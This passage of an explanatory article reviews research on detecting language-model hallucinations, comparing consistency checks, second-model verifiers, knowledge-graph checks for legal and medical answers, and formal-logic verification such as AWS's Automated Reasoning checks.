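Whether an error repeats also depends on the model. Dream and another of the four, LLaDA 8B, are diffusion models, which fill in an answer over many steps instead of writing it word by word. Both hallucinated on the same 347 questions. LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied in 181 cases, and the reverse happened in only 17.

Detectors that measure agreement between samples had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.55 on repeated errors, and between 0.80 and 0.96 on varied errors. Darshan and colleagues note that this comparison is partly circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. So for the two diffusion models, they trained a detector on how a single answer develops, with no information about the other samples. Its AUROC on repeated errors was higher, between 0.60 and 0.79. Repeated errors were still harder to detect than varied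 ones on all three datasets, although for Dream the difference was statistically significant on only one.

### Using a second model's hidden states

If models tend to repeat different errors, a second model may recognise an error that the first one can't. Of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6 per cent led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this in a detector that combines two hidden-state classifiers. One uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. The other uses those of a second model, the verifier, as it reads the question and the answer. The final score is

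score = (1 − λ) × (score from the original model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen for the best results on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, the second classifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different ones.

The size of the verifier matters. For answers from Qwen 2.5 7B to the science questions, the original classifier had an AUROC of 0.825:

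| Verifier | λ | Verifier alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The smallest gain is only 0.011, although Tan and colleagues describe the gains as substantial for every verifier. With the largest verifier, the best λ was 1, which gives the original model no weight. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using a stronger model that is more likely to answer correctly. A stronger verifier would still be useful, particularly for checking a commercial model whose hidden states are not public, but it wouldn't help detect a false answer that both models give.

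### Errors that survive a change of prompt

Resampling changes only the random choices a model makes while writing. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, changed the prompt instead. They use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where different prompts give a model almost the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. The three main ones were TruthfulQA, Med-HALT, which contains medical questions, and Wiki-FACTOR, which asks a model to pick the factually correct continuation of a text:

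| Benchmark | What changed in the prompt | Versions | Questions with more than one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of six solved examples | 50 | 14–23% |
| Med-HALT | Order of the answer options | 20 | 31–70% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording, by automatic paraphrase | 10 | 37–48% |

On Med-HALT, ten of the 16 models changed their answer to more than half of the questions. Llama 2 13B Chat changed its answer to 61 per cent of them, but its accuracy stayed close to 35 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Some of the other benchmarks produced more extreme results. On TrueFalse, a set of true and false statements, several of the weaker models changed their verdict on every statement, with an accuracy close to 50 per cent.

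A question counts as inconsistent here if even one version of the prompt produces a different answer, so using more versions raises the figure. The kind of change made to the prompt also affects it. Models are known to be sensitive to the order of answer options, which could explain part of the difference between Med-HALT and TruthfulQA.

To separate persistent errors from unstable ones, Ganesh and colleagues calculate the probability that two randomly chosen paraphrased versions of the prompt get the same answer. They treat an answer as consistent if this probability is at least 0.8. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct usually picked a sentence saying that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992, but he retired in 1989. The probability was 0.82, which is the value if nine versions out of ten get one answer and the tenth gets the other (0.9² + 0.1²), so this false answer passes the check.

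Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent in this sense, as one might expect from a benchmark built around misconceptions. Llama 3 8B Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. On Med-HALT, unstable answers were much more common.

Greater consistency didn't always come with greater accuracy. On Med-HALT, Llama 3 8B changed its answer to 48 per cent of questions and was 40 per cent accurate. The Instruct version changed its answer to only 31 per cent but was less accurate, at 35 per cent. In one case it recommended tetracycline for a pregnant woman regardless of the order of the options, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* describes a similar pattern in ten frontier models, measuring whether each model applies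 a concept the same way when writing an output and when judging it later. The more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes in a clinical setting. Ten models are too few to rule out other explanations, but the finding is a reason not to choose a medical model by its consistency alone.

### Do detectors track consistency or correctness?

Ganesh and colleagues also claim that existing detectors "detect consistency, not correctness". They tested four scores, two of which use the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. A third compares the hidden states for the question with and without the answer. The fourth, which they call SelfCheck, comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct, so it is closer to P(True) than to SelfCheckGPT's sampling method.

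A Wilcoxon test, which compares paired values, checked whether a detector's average score for each model's correct answers differed reliably from its average for the incorrect ones across the 16 models. A second test compared consistent and inconsistent answers in the same way. Four detectors and three benchmarks gave 12 tests of each kind. The difference was significant at the usual 5 per cent level in 11 of the 12 tests for consistency, but only 6 of the 12 for correctness. On TruthfulQA, where persistent errors dominate, none of the four detectors' scores distinguished correct from incorrect answers at that level.

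This is good evidence that the scores follow consistency more closely than correctness, but "not correctness" is too strong when half of the tests for correctness found a difference. The tests also show only whether the averages differ, not how well a score separates individual answers. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may have more predictive power than the tests capture. Oddly, lowering the consistency threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the number of significant results for correctness from six to four, although the threshold should not affect whether an answer is correct.

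### Correct answers that fail the check

A consistency check can also flag a correct answer if the model gets the test question wrong. Llama 2 70B agreed both that an albatross is an organism and that it isn't, so a negation check would have flagged its correct first answer. If a model mishandles one negated question in ten, asking one such question about each of the 80 correct answers in the earlier table would produce 8 false alarms. Averaging over several questions, as MetaQA does, helps if the mistakes are random, but not if the model mishandles negation the same way each time.

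Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, found that some models do misread negation in the same way. They built the NegHalu dataset from three existing hallucination benchmarks. GPT-4o inserted a "not" into each of 6,257 texts to make faithful texts hallucinated and hallucinated ones faithful. For example, the false statement "The Messenger starred Michael Sheen" became "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen". GPT-4o then checked the results in three runs at different temperatures, and the researchers kept the 1,950 texts that passed all three. They read them all and corrected fewer than 30.

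Four models judged whether each text was a hallucination, before and after the change. The largest part of the dataset has 1,200 texts, half of them faithful:

| Model | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, negated text | Negated hallucinations recognised (of 600) | Negated faithful texts recognised (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.4% | 48.5% | 504 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.6% | 50.7% | 422 | 186 |
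| Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 51.4% | 578 | 39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.3% | 42.0% | 467 | 37 |

Seo and colleagues call Llama 2 robust to negation because its accuracy changed little, but its accuracy on the original texts was already close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. All four models tended to label negated text as hallucinated whether or not it was. Adding solved examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and editing the model's stored knowledge did not reliably solve the problem. With four examples and step-by-step reasoning, Mistral reached 70.0 per cent on the original texts but only 51.9 per cent on the negated ones.

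Some of these mistakes may have little to do with negation. The sentence about Michael Sheen answered the question of which male actor starred in *The Messenger*. Its negation is true but doesn't answer the question, so a model could have rejected it for that reason. The models are also small, and Seo and colleagues ran Qwen3 with reasoning mode off, so the error rates may be much lower for current systems.

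NegHalu tests models as judges and does not run a consistency check, but its results suggest that a bias against negated text could cause both false alarms and missed hallucinations in such a check. If a correct answer is negative, such as "Michael Sheen was not in the film", a biased model may reject a reworded version of it, and MetaQA would count that against the answer. If a false answer is affirmative, the model may reject the true denial, and MetaQA would count that as support for the false answer.

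Correct answers can be unstable even without negation. When Ganesh and colleagues reordered the solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct sometimes said that a hare is faster than a tortoise and sometimes the reverse. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, they put typical accuracy at 25 to 30 per cent and the share of consistently correct answers at only 15 to 20 per cent. A check that flagged every unstable answer would therefore flag between a fifth and a half of the correct ones. Ganesh and colleagues argue that unstable correct answers deserve as much caution as wrong ones, because a different prompt could have produced an error. That is reasonable for lucky guesses, but withholding every unstable answer would lose many correct ones.

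### Can a different question break a repeated error?

Researchers who favour consistency checks accept that resampling misses repeated errors, and propose rewording the question. Alansari and Luqman distinguish methods that compare several answers to one question from methods that compare answers to several versions of it. *SAC3* (2023), which presents a method of the second kind, concludes that resampling alone is not enough when a model is consistently wrong. It reports that cross-checking questions with the same meaning can reduce persistent hallucinations, possibly because ambiguous questions cause some of these hallucinations. It also recommends comparing the model's answers with those of a second model.

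In MetaQA's example, the model repeated the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains but rejected it when it was reworded, which shows that a new question can expose a false answer. Tan and colleagues' results for P(True), which asks whether the proposed answer is true, are broader but less direct evidence. On self-consistent errors, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.75 for trivia and between 0.53 and 0.66 for science, while semantic entropy stayed near or below 0.5 for both. A new question can therefore recover some information that resampling can't, but much less on the science questions.

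Other repeated errors persist after rewording. The wrong retirement year remained through most of the paraphrases, and MetaQA missed more than half of GPT-4o's hallucinations on TruthfulQA-Enhanced. Yang and colleagues' overall scores don't separate errors that recur in every sample from errors that vary, so it's unclear how much of MetaQA's advantage comes from breaking repeated errors. A direct test would be to collect self-consistent errors as Tan and colleagues did, ask linked questions about each one, and count how many lead to a contradiction. The test would also need to include the same kinds of questions about correct answers, to measure false alarms.

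Whether a false answer passes probably depends on why the model was wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations that a model produces with certainty even though it has learned the right answer. Rewording the question might draw out that answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) likewise finds that changing the question works best when something specific in the prompt has distracted the model. If the model has learned a false fact, its answers can remain confident and consistent however the question is worded, and the most direct check is to compare them with outside evidence.

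## How are medical and legal answers checked against a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph can supply the outside evidence that a consistency check lacks. It stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (ibuprofen, treats, pain). Drowzee and the Wikidata benchmark used graphs to generate test questions, but a program can also break a finished answer into triples and look for each one in a graph. Checking against a reference graph, which covers a whole field such as medicine, tests whether the answer is true, while checking against a graph built from particular documents, such as a lease or a patient's records, tests whether the answer is faithful to them.

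### One claim, step by step

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot about painkillers. The chatbot replies, "You can safely take Nurofen with warfarin." Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, so the advice is false and dangerous. A graph-based check would handle it in four steps:

1. A language model turns the sentence into a triple: (Nurofen, is safe with, warfarin).
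2. The program looks for both names in the graph. "Warfarin" has an exact match. "Nurofen" has a match only if the graph lists it as another name for ibuprofen.
3. The program looks up how the graph links the two drugs and finds (ibuprofen, increases bleeding risk with, warfarin).
4. The program compares this relation with the one in the claim, finds a conflict and lowers the answer's score.

With a different graph, the same claim could get a different result:

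| Contents of the graph | Result for the claim |
|---|---|
| Both drugs, linked by "is safe with" | Supported |
| Both drugs, linked by "increases bleeding risk with" | Contradicted |
| Both drugs, with no link between them | No evidence |
| Warfarin and ibuprofen, but not the name "Nurofen" | Unverifiable |

The last row shows a failure of name matching. The graph contains the fact that would expose the error but stores it under "ibuprofen", so the program can't find it. Accepting similar spellings would fix some such failures but cause others. For example, the program might confuse Celebrex, a painkiller, with Celexa, an antidepressant.

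A contradiction between an answer and the graph is good evidence that the answer is false, but a claim that is missing from the graph is harder to interpret. A program that treats every missing claim as false, as Drowzee's negation rule does, will flag correct answers about new drugs, while one that ignores missing claims will let invented facts pass. The systems below handle missing claims differently, and it is hard to make sense of their scores without knowing which approach each one takes.

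### Legal answers and swapped parties

Many automatic measures of text quality score an answer by its similarity to another text. BERTScore, a common one, uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities, so one wrong name barely changes the score. Suppose a lease says "Tenant shall pay rent to Landlord on the first business day of each month" and an answer swaps the two parties. If the two swapped words have a similarity of 0.9 and the other twelve have a similarity of 1, the average is still 0.99, even though the landlord now pays the tenant. A wrong statute or year also barely lowers the score, because terms like "2024" and "2025" appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors.

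Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, present a check designed for such errors. It is meant for legal assistants that retrieve documents and then answer from them. HalluGraph builds one graph from the source documents, one from the question and one from the answer. A tagging program finds the entities, such as people, organisations, dates and legal provisions, and a small language model such as Llama 3.1 8B lists the relations between them. HalluGraph then calculates two scores:

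entity grounding = (answer entities found in the source or question) / (all entities in the answer)

relation preservation = (answer relations found in the source or question) / (all relations in the answer)

An entity counts as found if its type and its text both match, after minor differences in the text have been removed. A relation needs matching entities at both ends and a compatible label. The final score is a weighted average:

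fidelity = α × (entity grounding) + (1 − α) × (relation preservation)

Noël and colleagues tuned α by cross-validation, which typically gave about 0.7. If the model extracts no relations from the answer, HalluGraph leaves out relation preservation.

In the rent example, both parties appear in the lease, so entity grounding is 1. The reversed relation doesn't appear there, so relation preservation is 0, and fidelity is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. Suppose a correct answer has four entities and two relations, but the extractor missed one of those entities and its relation in the lease. Fidelity is then 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675. The correct answer scores lower than the swapped one, so no threshold could flag the swap without also flagging the correct answer.

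HalluGraph also lowers the score by the same amount whether the source contradicts a relation or omits it. This is reasonable for a faithfulness check, because an answer about a lease shouldn't add terms to it. It is riskier that HalluGraph counts the question as a source. If a user asks why a court ruled for Smith when it ruled against him, the question can count as support for an answer that repeats the mistake.

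The test set had 550 pairs of questions and answers about 25 commercial leases, and 550 about 25 appellate court opinions. The researchers made false answers by altering correct ones. Some got a new name, such as "Parkview Realty Inc." for "Westfield Properties LLC", and others a contradiction, such as a calculation that doesn't add up. The AUROCs were:

| Test set | HalluGraph | Natural language inference | BERTScore |
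|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Court opinions | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

BERTScore did little better than chance, as the rent example suggests. But the inference model, a general-purpose tool with no legal knowledge, nearly matched HalluGraph on leases, and HalluGraph had a clear lead only on court opinions.

Most of the method's performance comes from checking names. Entity grounding alone had an AUROC of 0.87, relation preservation alone had 0.65, and the combination had 0.89. The test set favours entity grounding because it includes errors such as naming a company that the lease never mentions, which that score detects. Noël and colleagues warn that swapping tenant and landlord could be catastrophic, but they give no separate result for swaps, which entity grounding can't detect.

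HalluGraph needs long texts with many entities. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.42, below chance, because more than 70 per cent of the examples produced empty or nearly empty graphs. *GraphEval* (2024), an earlier method, splits a text into triples, has an inference model check each one, and flags the text if any triple fails. Adding this step to three existing inference-based detectors raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hallucinated and on faithful texts) by 6.2 points on average. It had a similar limitation to HalluGraph, making almost no difference on one dataset where the texts averaged only 18 words. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) describes a later version that also extracts triples from the source and compares each output triple only with its closest matches there.

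*GraphEval* therefore tested an addition to existing detectors. HalluGraph was tested on its own, so we don't know how many errors it caught that the inference model missed.

### Medical answers and a reference graph

In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested FAITH, a system that checks medical answers without a reference answer. Their graph was the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies. The 2025 edition they used has 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million relationships.

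GPT-4o extracts the claims from an answer as triples, using five examples written by clinicians. It is prompted over several rounds to look for missed claims and recheck the ones it has found. The UMLS gives all the names of a concept the same identifier, so FAITH can match "haemoptysis" (coughing up blood) with the American spelling "hemoptysis". If a name has no match, FAITH labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.

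For each remaining claim, FAITH finds the shortest path between the two entities in the graph. The score is

claim score = S / D

where S is the average cosine similarity between the claim's relation and the relations on the path. Cosine similarity compares two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. D is a penalty that grows with the length of the path. If the entities are directly linked, D = 1/u, where u measures how closely the link's relation is associated with the claim's relation in the graph. If one other entity lies between them,

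D = e^(100 × P)/u₁ + 1/u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the values for the two links and P is the PageRank of the entity in the middle, a measure of how well connected it is. Suppose S is 0.8 and every u is 1. A direct link scores 0.8. A path through a specialised entity with a PageRank close to 0 scores 0.8/2 = 0.40, and a path through a very generic one with a PageRank of 0.01 scores only 0.8/3.72 = 0.22. The penalty makes sense because nearly any two medical terms are connected through a concept as general as "disease".

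The answer's score is the average of its claims' scores. It ranges from −1 to 1, and negative values suggest a contradiction. Leaving out unverifiable claims can raise this average. Suppose an answer makes two correct claims, which score 0.6 and 0.4, and falsely adds that Nurofen is safe to take with warfarin. If FAITH matches "Nurofen" to ibuprofen and scores the false claim at −0.5, the average is 0.17. If the match fails, FAITH leaves out this dangerous claim and the average rises to 0.50.

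Cosine similarity can also miss contradictions. "Is safe with" and "increases bleeding risk with" both occur in texts about combining drugs, so their vectors may be similar even though they contradict each other. BERTScore has the same problem with "tenant" and "landlord". Despite this weakness, FAITH separated true from false claims on two sets of 750 and 300 medical claims.

Zhou and colleagues compared FAITH with expert opinion by asking 20 UK clinicians to rate answers to 16 questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and official sources, and at least two clinicians rated each one. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the ratings, higher than any other method's. The other methods included BERTScore, three older graph-based methods and FActScore, which uses a language model to check individual facts. BLEU-4, which measures word overlap, had a correlation of 0.081.

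The evidence is limited despite the number of clinicians, because 16 questions with three answers each give at most 48 answers. A sample of that size would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.82. A separate test on 345 language-model summaries of clinical trials provides some support, with a correlation with expert ratings of 0.61, again the highest of the methods compared.

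FAITH was less precise at finding the specific error. The clinicians marked the worst claim in each answer they rated less than fully factual, and FAITH identified it with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6 per cent of these answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims. Narrowing the search to five claims would help a reviewer with a long answer but would be little help with a short one.

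All of these tests used FAITH on its own. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues used it to decide which of GPT-4o's answers to medical exam questions to withhold. Withholding the answers with the lowest FAITH scores improved accuracy on the rest more than withholding those the model was most uncertain about. The experiment didn't combine the two scores, but Zhou and colleagues recommend combining FAITH with other detectors, since it targets factual errors and semantic entropy targets confabulations.

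### A separate graph for each patient

A reference graph can show that aspirin thins the blood, but not whether a particular patient takes it. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate graph from each patient's hospital records to check discharge summaries, which tell patients and their doctors what happened during a stay. Each graph links the patient to diagnoses, drugs, test results, symptoms and procedures. CuraView uses GraphRAG, a Microsoft method that converts documents into a graph and retrieves evidence from it.

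For each sentence of the summary, CuraView retrieves the 20 most relevant entities along with their neighbours. A language model then compares the sentence with this evidence and assigns a grade:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Explicit support | The summary mentions pneumonia, and the records list it as a diagnosis |
| E2 | Indirect support | The summary mentions diabetes, and the records show long-term use of metformin |
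| E3 | No support | The summary mentions an appendectomy, and the records contain no trace of one |
| E4 | Contradiction | The summary gives an aspirin dose of 325 mg, and the records say 81 mg |

Ye and colleagues count E3 and E4 as hallucinations and treat E4 as the safety-critical class. CuraView's main F1 score, 0.831, is for E4 only.

The data came from 250 emergency patients at one US hospital. The researchers used 200 patients for training and validation and the other 50, whose summaries contained 1,103 sentences, for testing. A language model inserted errors of seven types, such as wrong diagnoses, wrong doses and reversed negations, and its own log of these changes supplied the correct labels. A manual review of a sample agreed with about 97 per cent of the labels. With E4 hallucinations as the positive class, the results were:

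| Model that judged the sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no special training | 0.779 | 0.430 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3-Plus, a larger commercial model | 0.842 | 0.745 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3 14B, trained on filtered examples | 0.765 | 0.909 | 0.831 |

All three models had access to the graph, so the rise from 0.554 to 0.831 shows what training adds, not what the graph adds.

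To measure the graph's value, Ye and colleagues built two comparison systems that use the same records without a graph. One retrieves passages from the records as plain text. The other generates questions from each sentence and compares the answers with the records. Their F1 scores were 0.639 and 0.631. Ye and colleagues report that CuraView leads by about 0.2, but they compare a specially trained model on E4 errors with Qwen3-Plus, which had no special training, on errors of every kind. The closest available match is Qwen3-Plus with CuraView's graph, which had an F1 of 0.658 on E3 and E4 errors together. In that comparison, the graph adds only 0.02 to 0.03 to F1.

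Adapting the graph to medicine seemed to matter much more. GraphRAG's default prompts produced a fragmented graph, so the researchers wrote new ones that grouped related laboratory tests, allowed only one patient entity per record and standardised names, so that "T2DM" and "type 2 diabetes mellitus" became one entity. For one representative patient, the changes were:

| | Default prompts | Medical prompts |
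|---|---|---|
| Entities | 240 | 58 |
| Laboratory test entities | 35 | 6 |
| Patient entities | 3 | 1 |
| Disconnected parts of the graph | 7 | 1 |

Ye and colleagues report that detection F1 rose from 0.553 to 0.791, but they don't name the model behind either figure. Both are suspiciously close to scores in the main results, 0.554 for untrained Qwen3 14B and 0.791 for Qwen3-Plus. If the two runs used different models, part of the improvement comes from the change of model rather than the graph.

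The high E4 score may also be a poor measure of how well CuraView detects the most common errors in practice. The researchers ran CuraView on discharge summaries that Meditron-7B, a medical language model, had written for 25 patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classified 38 of the 45 as invented facts, which belong to E3. No clinician checked these flags, and some may be false alarms. In the main test, CuraView wrongly flagged a sentence about an intravenous infusion because the treatment was missing from the procedure records and only the discharge instructions implied it. If the breakdown is roughly right, E4 accounts for only 7 of the 45 flagged sentences.

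CuraView's graph is part of the detector, since it supplies the evidence the language model uses to make its judgment. Ye and colleagues did not test adding the graph to semantic entropy or any other base detector.

### What supplied medical knowledge adds to a detector

*MedHallu* tests the same detectors with and without medical knowledge, so its results show more directly what the knowledge adds. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, took 10,000 questions and correct answers from PubMedQA, a dataset based on medical research abstracts, and had Qwen2.5 14B write a false answer to each. Language models then judged whether an answer was hallucinated, first from the question and answer alone and then with a passage containing the relevant knowledge. The passage is ordinary text, not a graph. With hallucinations as the positive class, some of the F1 scores were:

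| Model | Without knowledge | With knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.619 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.522 | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.606 | 0.676 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model | 0.484 | 0.424 |

The reported average for the general-purpose models, excluding GPT-4o, rose from 0.533 to 0.784, although the nine individual scores average 0.554 and 0.789. The average for four medical models rose less, from 0.522 to 0.660. OpenBioLLM got worse, although Pandit and colleagues write that every model benefited.

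Flagging every answer as hallucinated would give an F1 of 0.667 if half of the answers were false. Without knowledge, every model in the table except GPT-4o scored below that. With knowledge, Qwen2.5 3B scored barely above it, and its precision of 0.514 suggests that it flagged almost every answer. The larger models scored 0.8 or higher, well above 0.667, so the knowledge clearly helped them.

The gain is probably an upper limit for a working system, because the detector received the passage on which the correct answer was based, whereas a real system would have to find its own evidence. The selection of false answers may also have exaggerated the gain. The researchers normally kept a false answer only if it fooled at least one of three models without access to the passage. GPT-4o mini was one of the three, so its score without knowledge may be unusually low. The selection probably doesn't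 explain the whole gain, because Llama 3.1 8B was not one of the three and its score still rose by 0.275.

The models also gave definite verdicts more often when they had the passage. When they could reply "not sure", GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on 34 per cent of the answers without the passage and 95 per cent with it. Even with the passage, its F1 was 0.811 on the hardest false answers, compared with 0.947 on the easiest. A newer system, *CareGuardAI* (2026), had an F1 of 0.785 on 200 *MedHallu* samples and was also weaker on errors that sounded plausible.

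These gains might not carry over to a graph-based check, because *MedHallu* uses a broader definition of hallucination. In 76 per cent of its examples, the answer misinterprets the question. *MedHallu* illustrates this with a question about whether high doses of vitamin C improve survival in sepsis. The "hallucinated" answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function. This is irrelevant to the question but true, so a medical graph would support it.

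### Errors that a graph-based check can miss

A graph check depends on the graph being complete, current and correct. FAITH's performance fell when Zhou and colleagues randomly deleted 20 per cent of the UMLS's entities, or added 20 per cent more links at random. Unlike these random deletions, real gaps are likely to be largest for new drugs and recent research. A graph can also contradict a correct answer if medical advice has changed since the graph was last updated. A graph built from the source documents avoids this problem but includes any errors in them. If a legal assistant retrieves an opinion that a higher court has since overturned, HalluGraph will pass an answer that follows the opinion faithfully.

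Triple extraction can also fail, and if it misses a false claim, no later step can catch it. HalluGraph's AUROC fell from 0.94 on standard leases to 0.85 on leases with convoluted clauses, which Noël and colleagues attribute to missed entities. CuraView missed some contradictions because it did not match "adult-onset diabetes" to type 2 diabetes.

The reported scores also depend on where the errors in the test came from. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, argues that detector scores are hard to compare across benchmarks that obtained their outputs and labels in different ways. HalluGraph, CuraView and *MedHallu* all used deliberately inserted errors, mostly produced with a language model. Such errors tend to be small changes to an otherwise correct text, while the Meditron summaries suggest that a model that hasn't been asked to make errors more often adds events that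 never happened.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found that the hardest error to create artificially in legal briefs was a real case cited for something it doesn't say. So they supplemented their inserted errors with 300 descriptions of court rulings written by language models, and checked each one by hand. Only 42 were accurate. They also quote a real filing in which an attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point about proving defamation that the case doesn't address. Because the case exists, confirming its name would not expose the error, and a checker has to compare the claim with the ruling.

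That comparison is difficult with triples, which express simple links well but lose much of their context. A triple such as (patient, has symptom, chest pain) has no place for the word "severe", and CuraView missed that word when its error generator inserted it. Ye and colleagues give the example of a statement that doctors stopped a drug because the patient's kidney function had improved. The records may confirm both events without showing that one caused the other. In law, the missing part is often a condition. A lease might allow a tenant to sublet only after the first year and with the landlord's written consent. If the extractor reduces this to (tenant, may sublet, premises), an answer that leaves out both conditions will still match the graph.

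## What does writing a domain's rules in formal logic achieve?

A rule in formal logic can keep the conditions that a triple drops. The lease's rule on subletting, for example, becomes

maySublet ↔ (monthsElapsed ≥ 12 ∧ hasWrittenConsent)

where ↔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". A program can then work out that "the tenant may sublet" doesn't follow from the lease unless both conditions hold. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a check of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc. In AWS's own tests, ARc approved very few wrong answers but also failed to approve most of the right ones. Its proofs also depend on a language model having translated the text into logic correctly.

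### Translating text into logic

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used language models to translate the premises and conclusion of short logic problems into formulas. A theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then labelled each conclusion true, false or uncertain. The system sampled ten translations of each problem and took the most common label.

On problems written by experts, GPT-4's "true" and "false" labels were right 93 per cent of the time when it used the prover, compared with 81 per cent when it reasoned step by step in English. But it found only 60 per cent of the true and false conclusions with the prover, compared with 75 per cent without it. Olausson and colleagues explain that translating English into logic often loses information but rarely adds any. One problem had a rule about people who read books and a premise that Harry had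 read *Walden*. The formulas left out the obvious fact that Harry is a person, so the prover couldn't apply the rule and returned "uncertain".

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, measured the share of translations that a solver could run. For GPT-4 it was 79.9 per cent on the expert-written problems and 32.6 per cent on questions from the US law school admission test. When they sent the solver's error messages back to the model, the shares rose to 85.8 and 39.8 per cent, but the accuracy of the runnable translations fell slightly. A formula can be grammatical and still wrong, as when GPT-4 confused "above" with "below". Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

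### How ARc reaches a verdict

LINC and Logic-LM translate the background facts again for every problem, but ARc translates a policy document once, so an expert can correct the rules before anyone relies on them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the system's four steps. All but one of the researchers work for AWS. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) released the first version of the paper that November.

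1. A language model reads the policy in sections and writes a set of variables and rules. A program then merges variables that mean the same thing.
2. Three language models separately translate a question and its answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion, which is the claim to be tested.
3. A solver compares the translations. The confidence in each one is the share of the three that imply the same claim. By default, all three must agree.
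4. The solver tests the conclusion against the premises and the policy's rules.

The fourth step has four possible verdicts. In the table, M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion. The sign ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not".

| Verdict | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | M ⊨ ¬P |
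| Invalid | Given the rules and premises, the conclusion must be false | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C |
| Valid | Given the rules and premises, the conclusion must be true | M ∧ P ⊨ C |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | M ∧ P ⊭ C and M ∧ P ⊭ ¬C |

To test whether a conclusion is valid, the solver searches for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows. The solver must first check whether the premises are "impossible", meaning that they contradict the rules. If they did, no case would satisfy both, and every conclusion would pass as valid.

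ARc doesn't always reach one of these verdicts. It returns "translation ambiguous" if the translations disagree, "no translations" if the policy's variables can't express the text, and "too complex" if the text is too long.

### The park admission example

An and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with the pricing rules of an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in batches of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 per cent. A 10 per cent tax applies to the final expense.

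A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies that $35.40 is not enough. The cost depends on whether she buys credits:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Fee after the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| Fee with the $10 charge | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of the credits | – | $9.00 |
| Remainder in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
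| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short, but with 15 credits she can get in. "Not enough" therefore doesn't follow from the policy, and ARc's verdict is "satisfiable". It also returns one set of values that makes the answer true and another that makes it false. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged the chatbot's answer valid. Both assumed that credits couldn't help because they reduce the discount.

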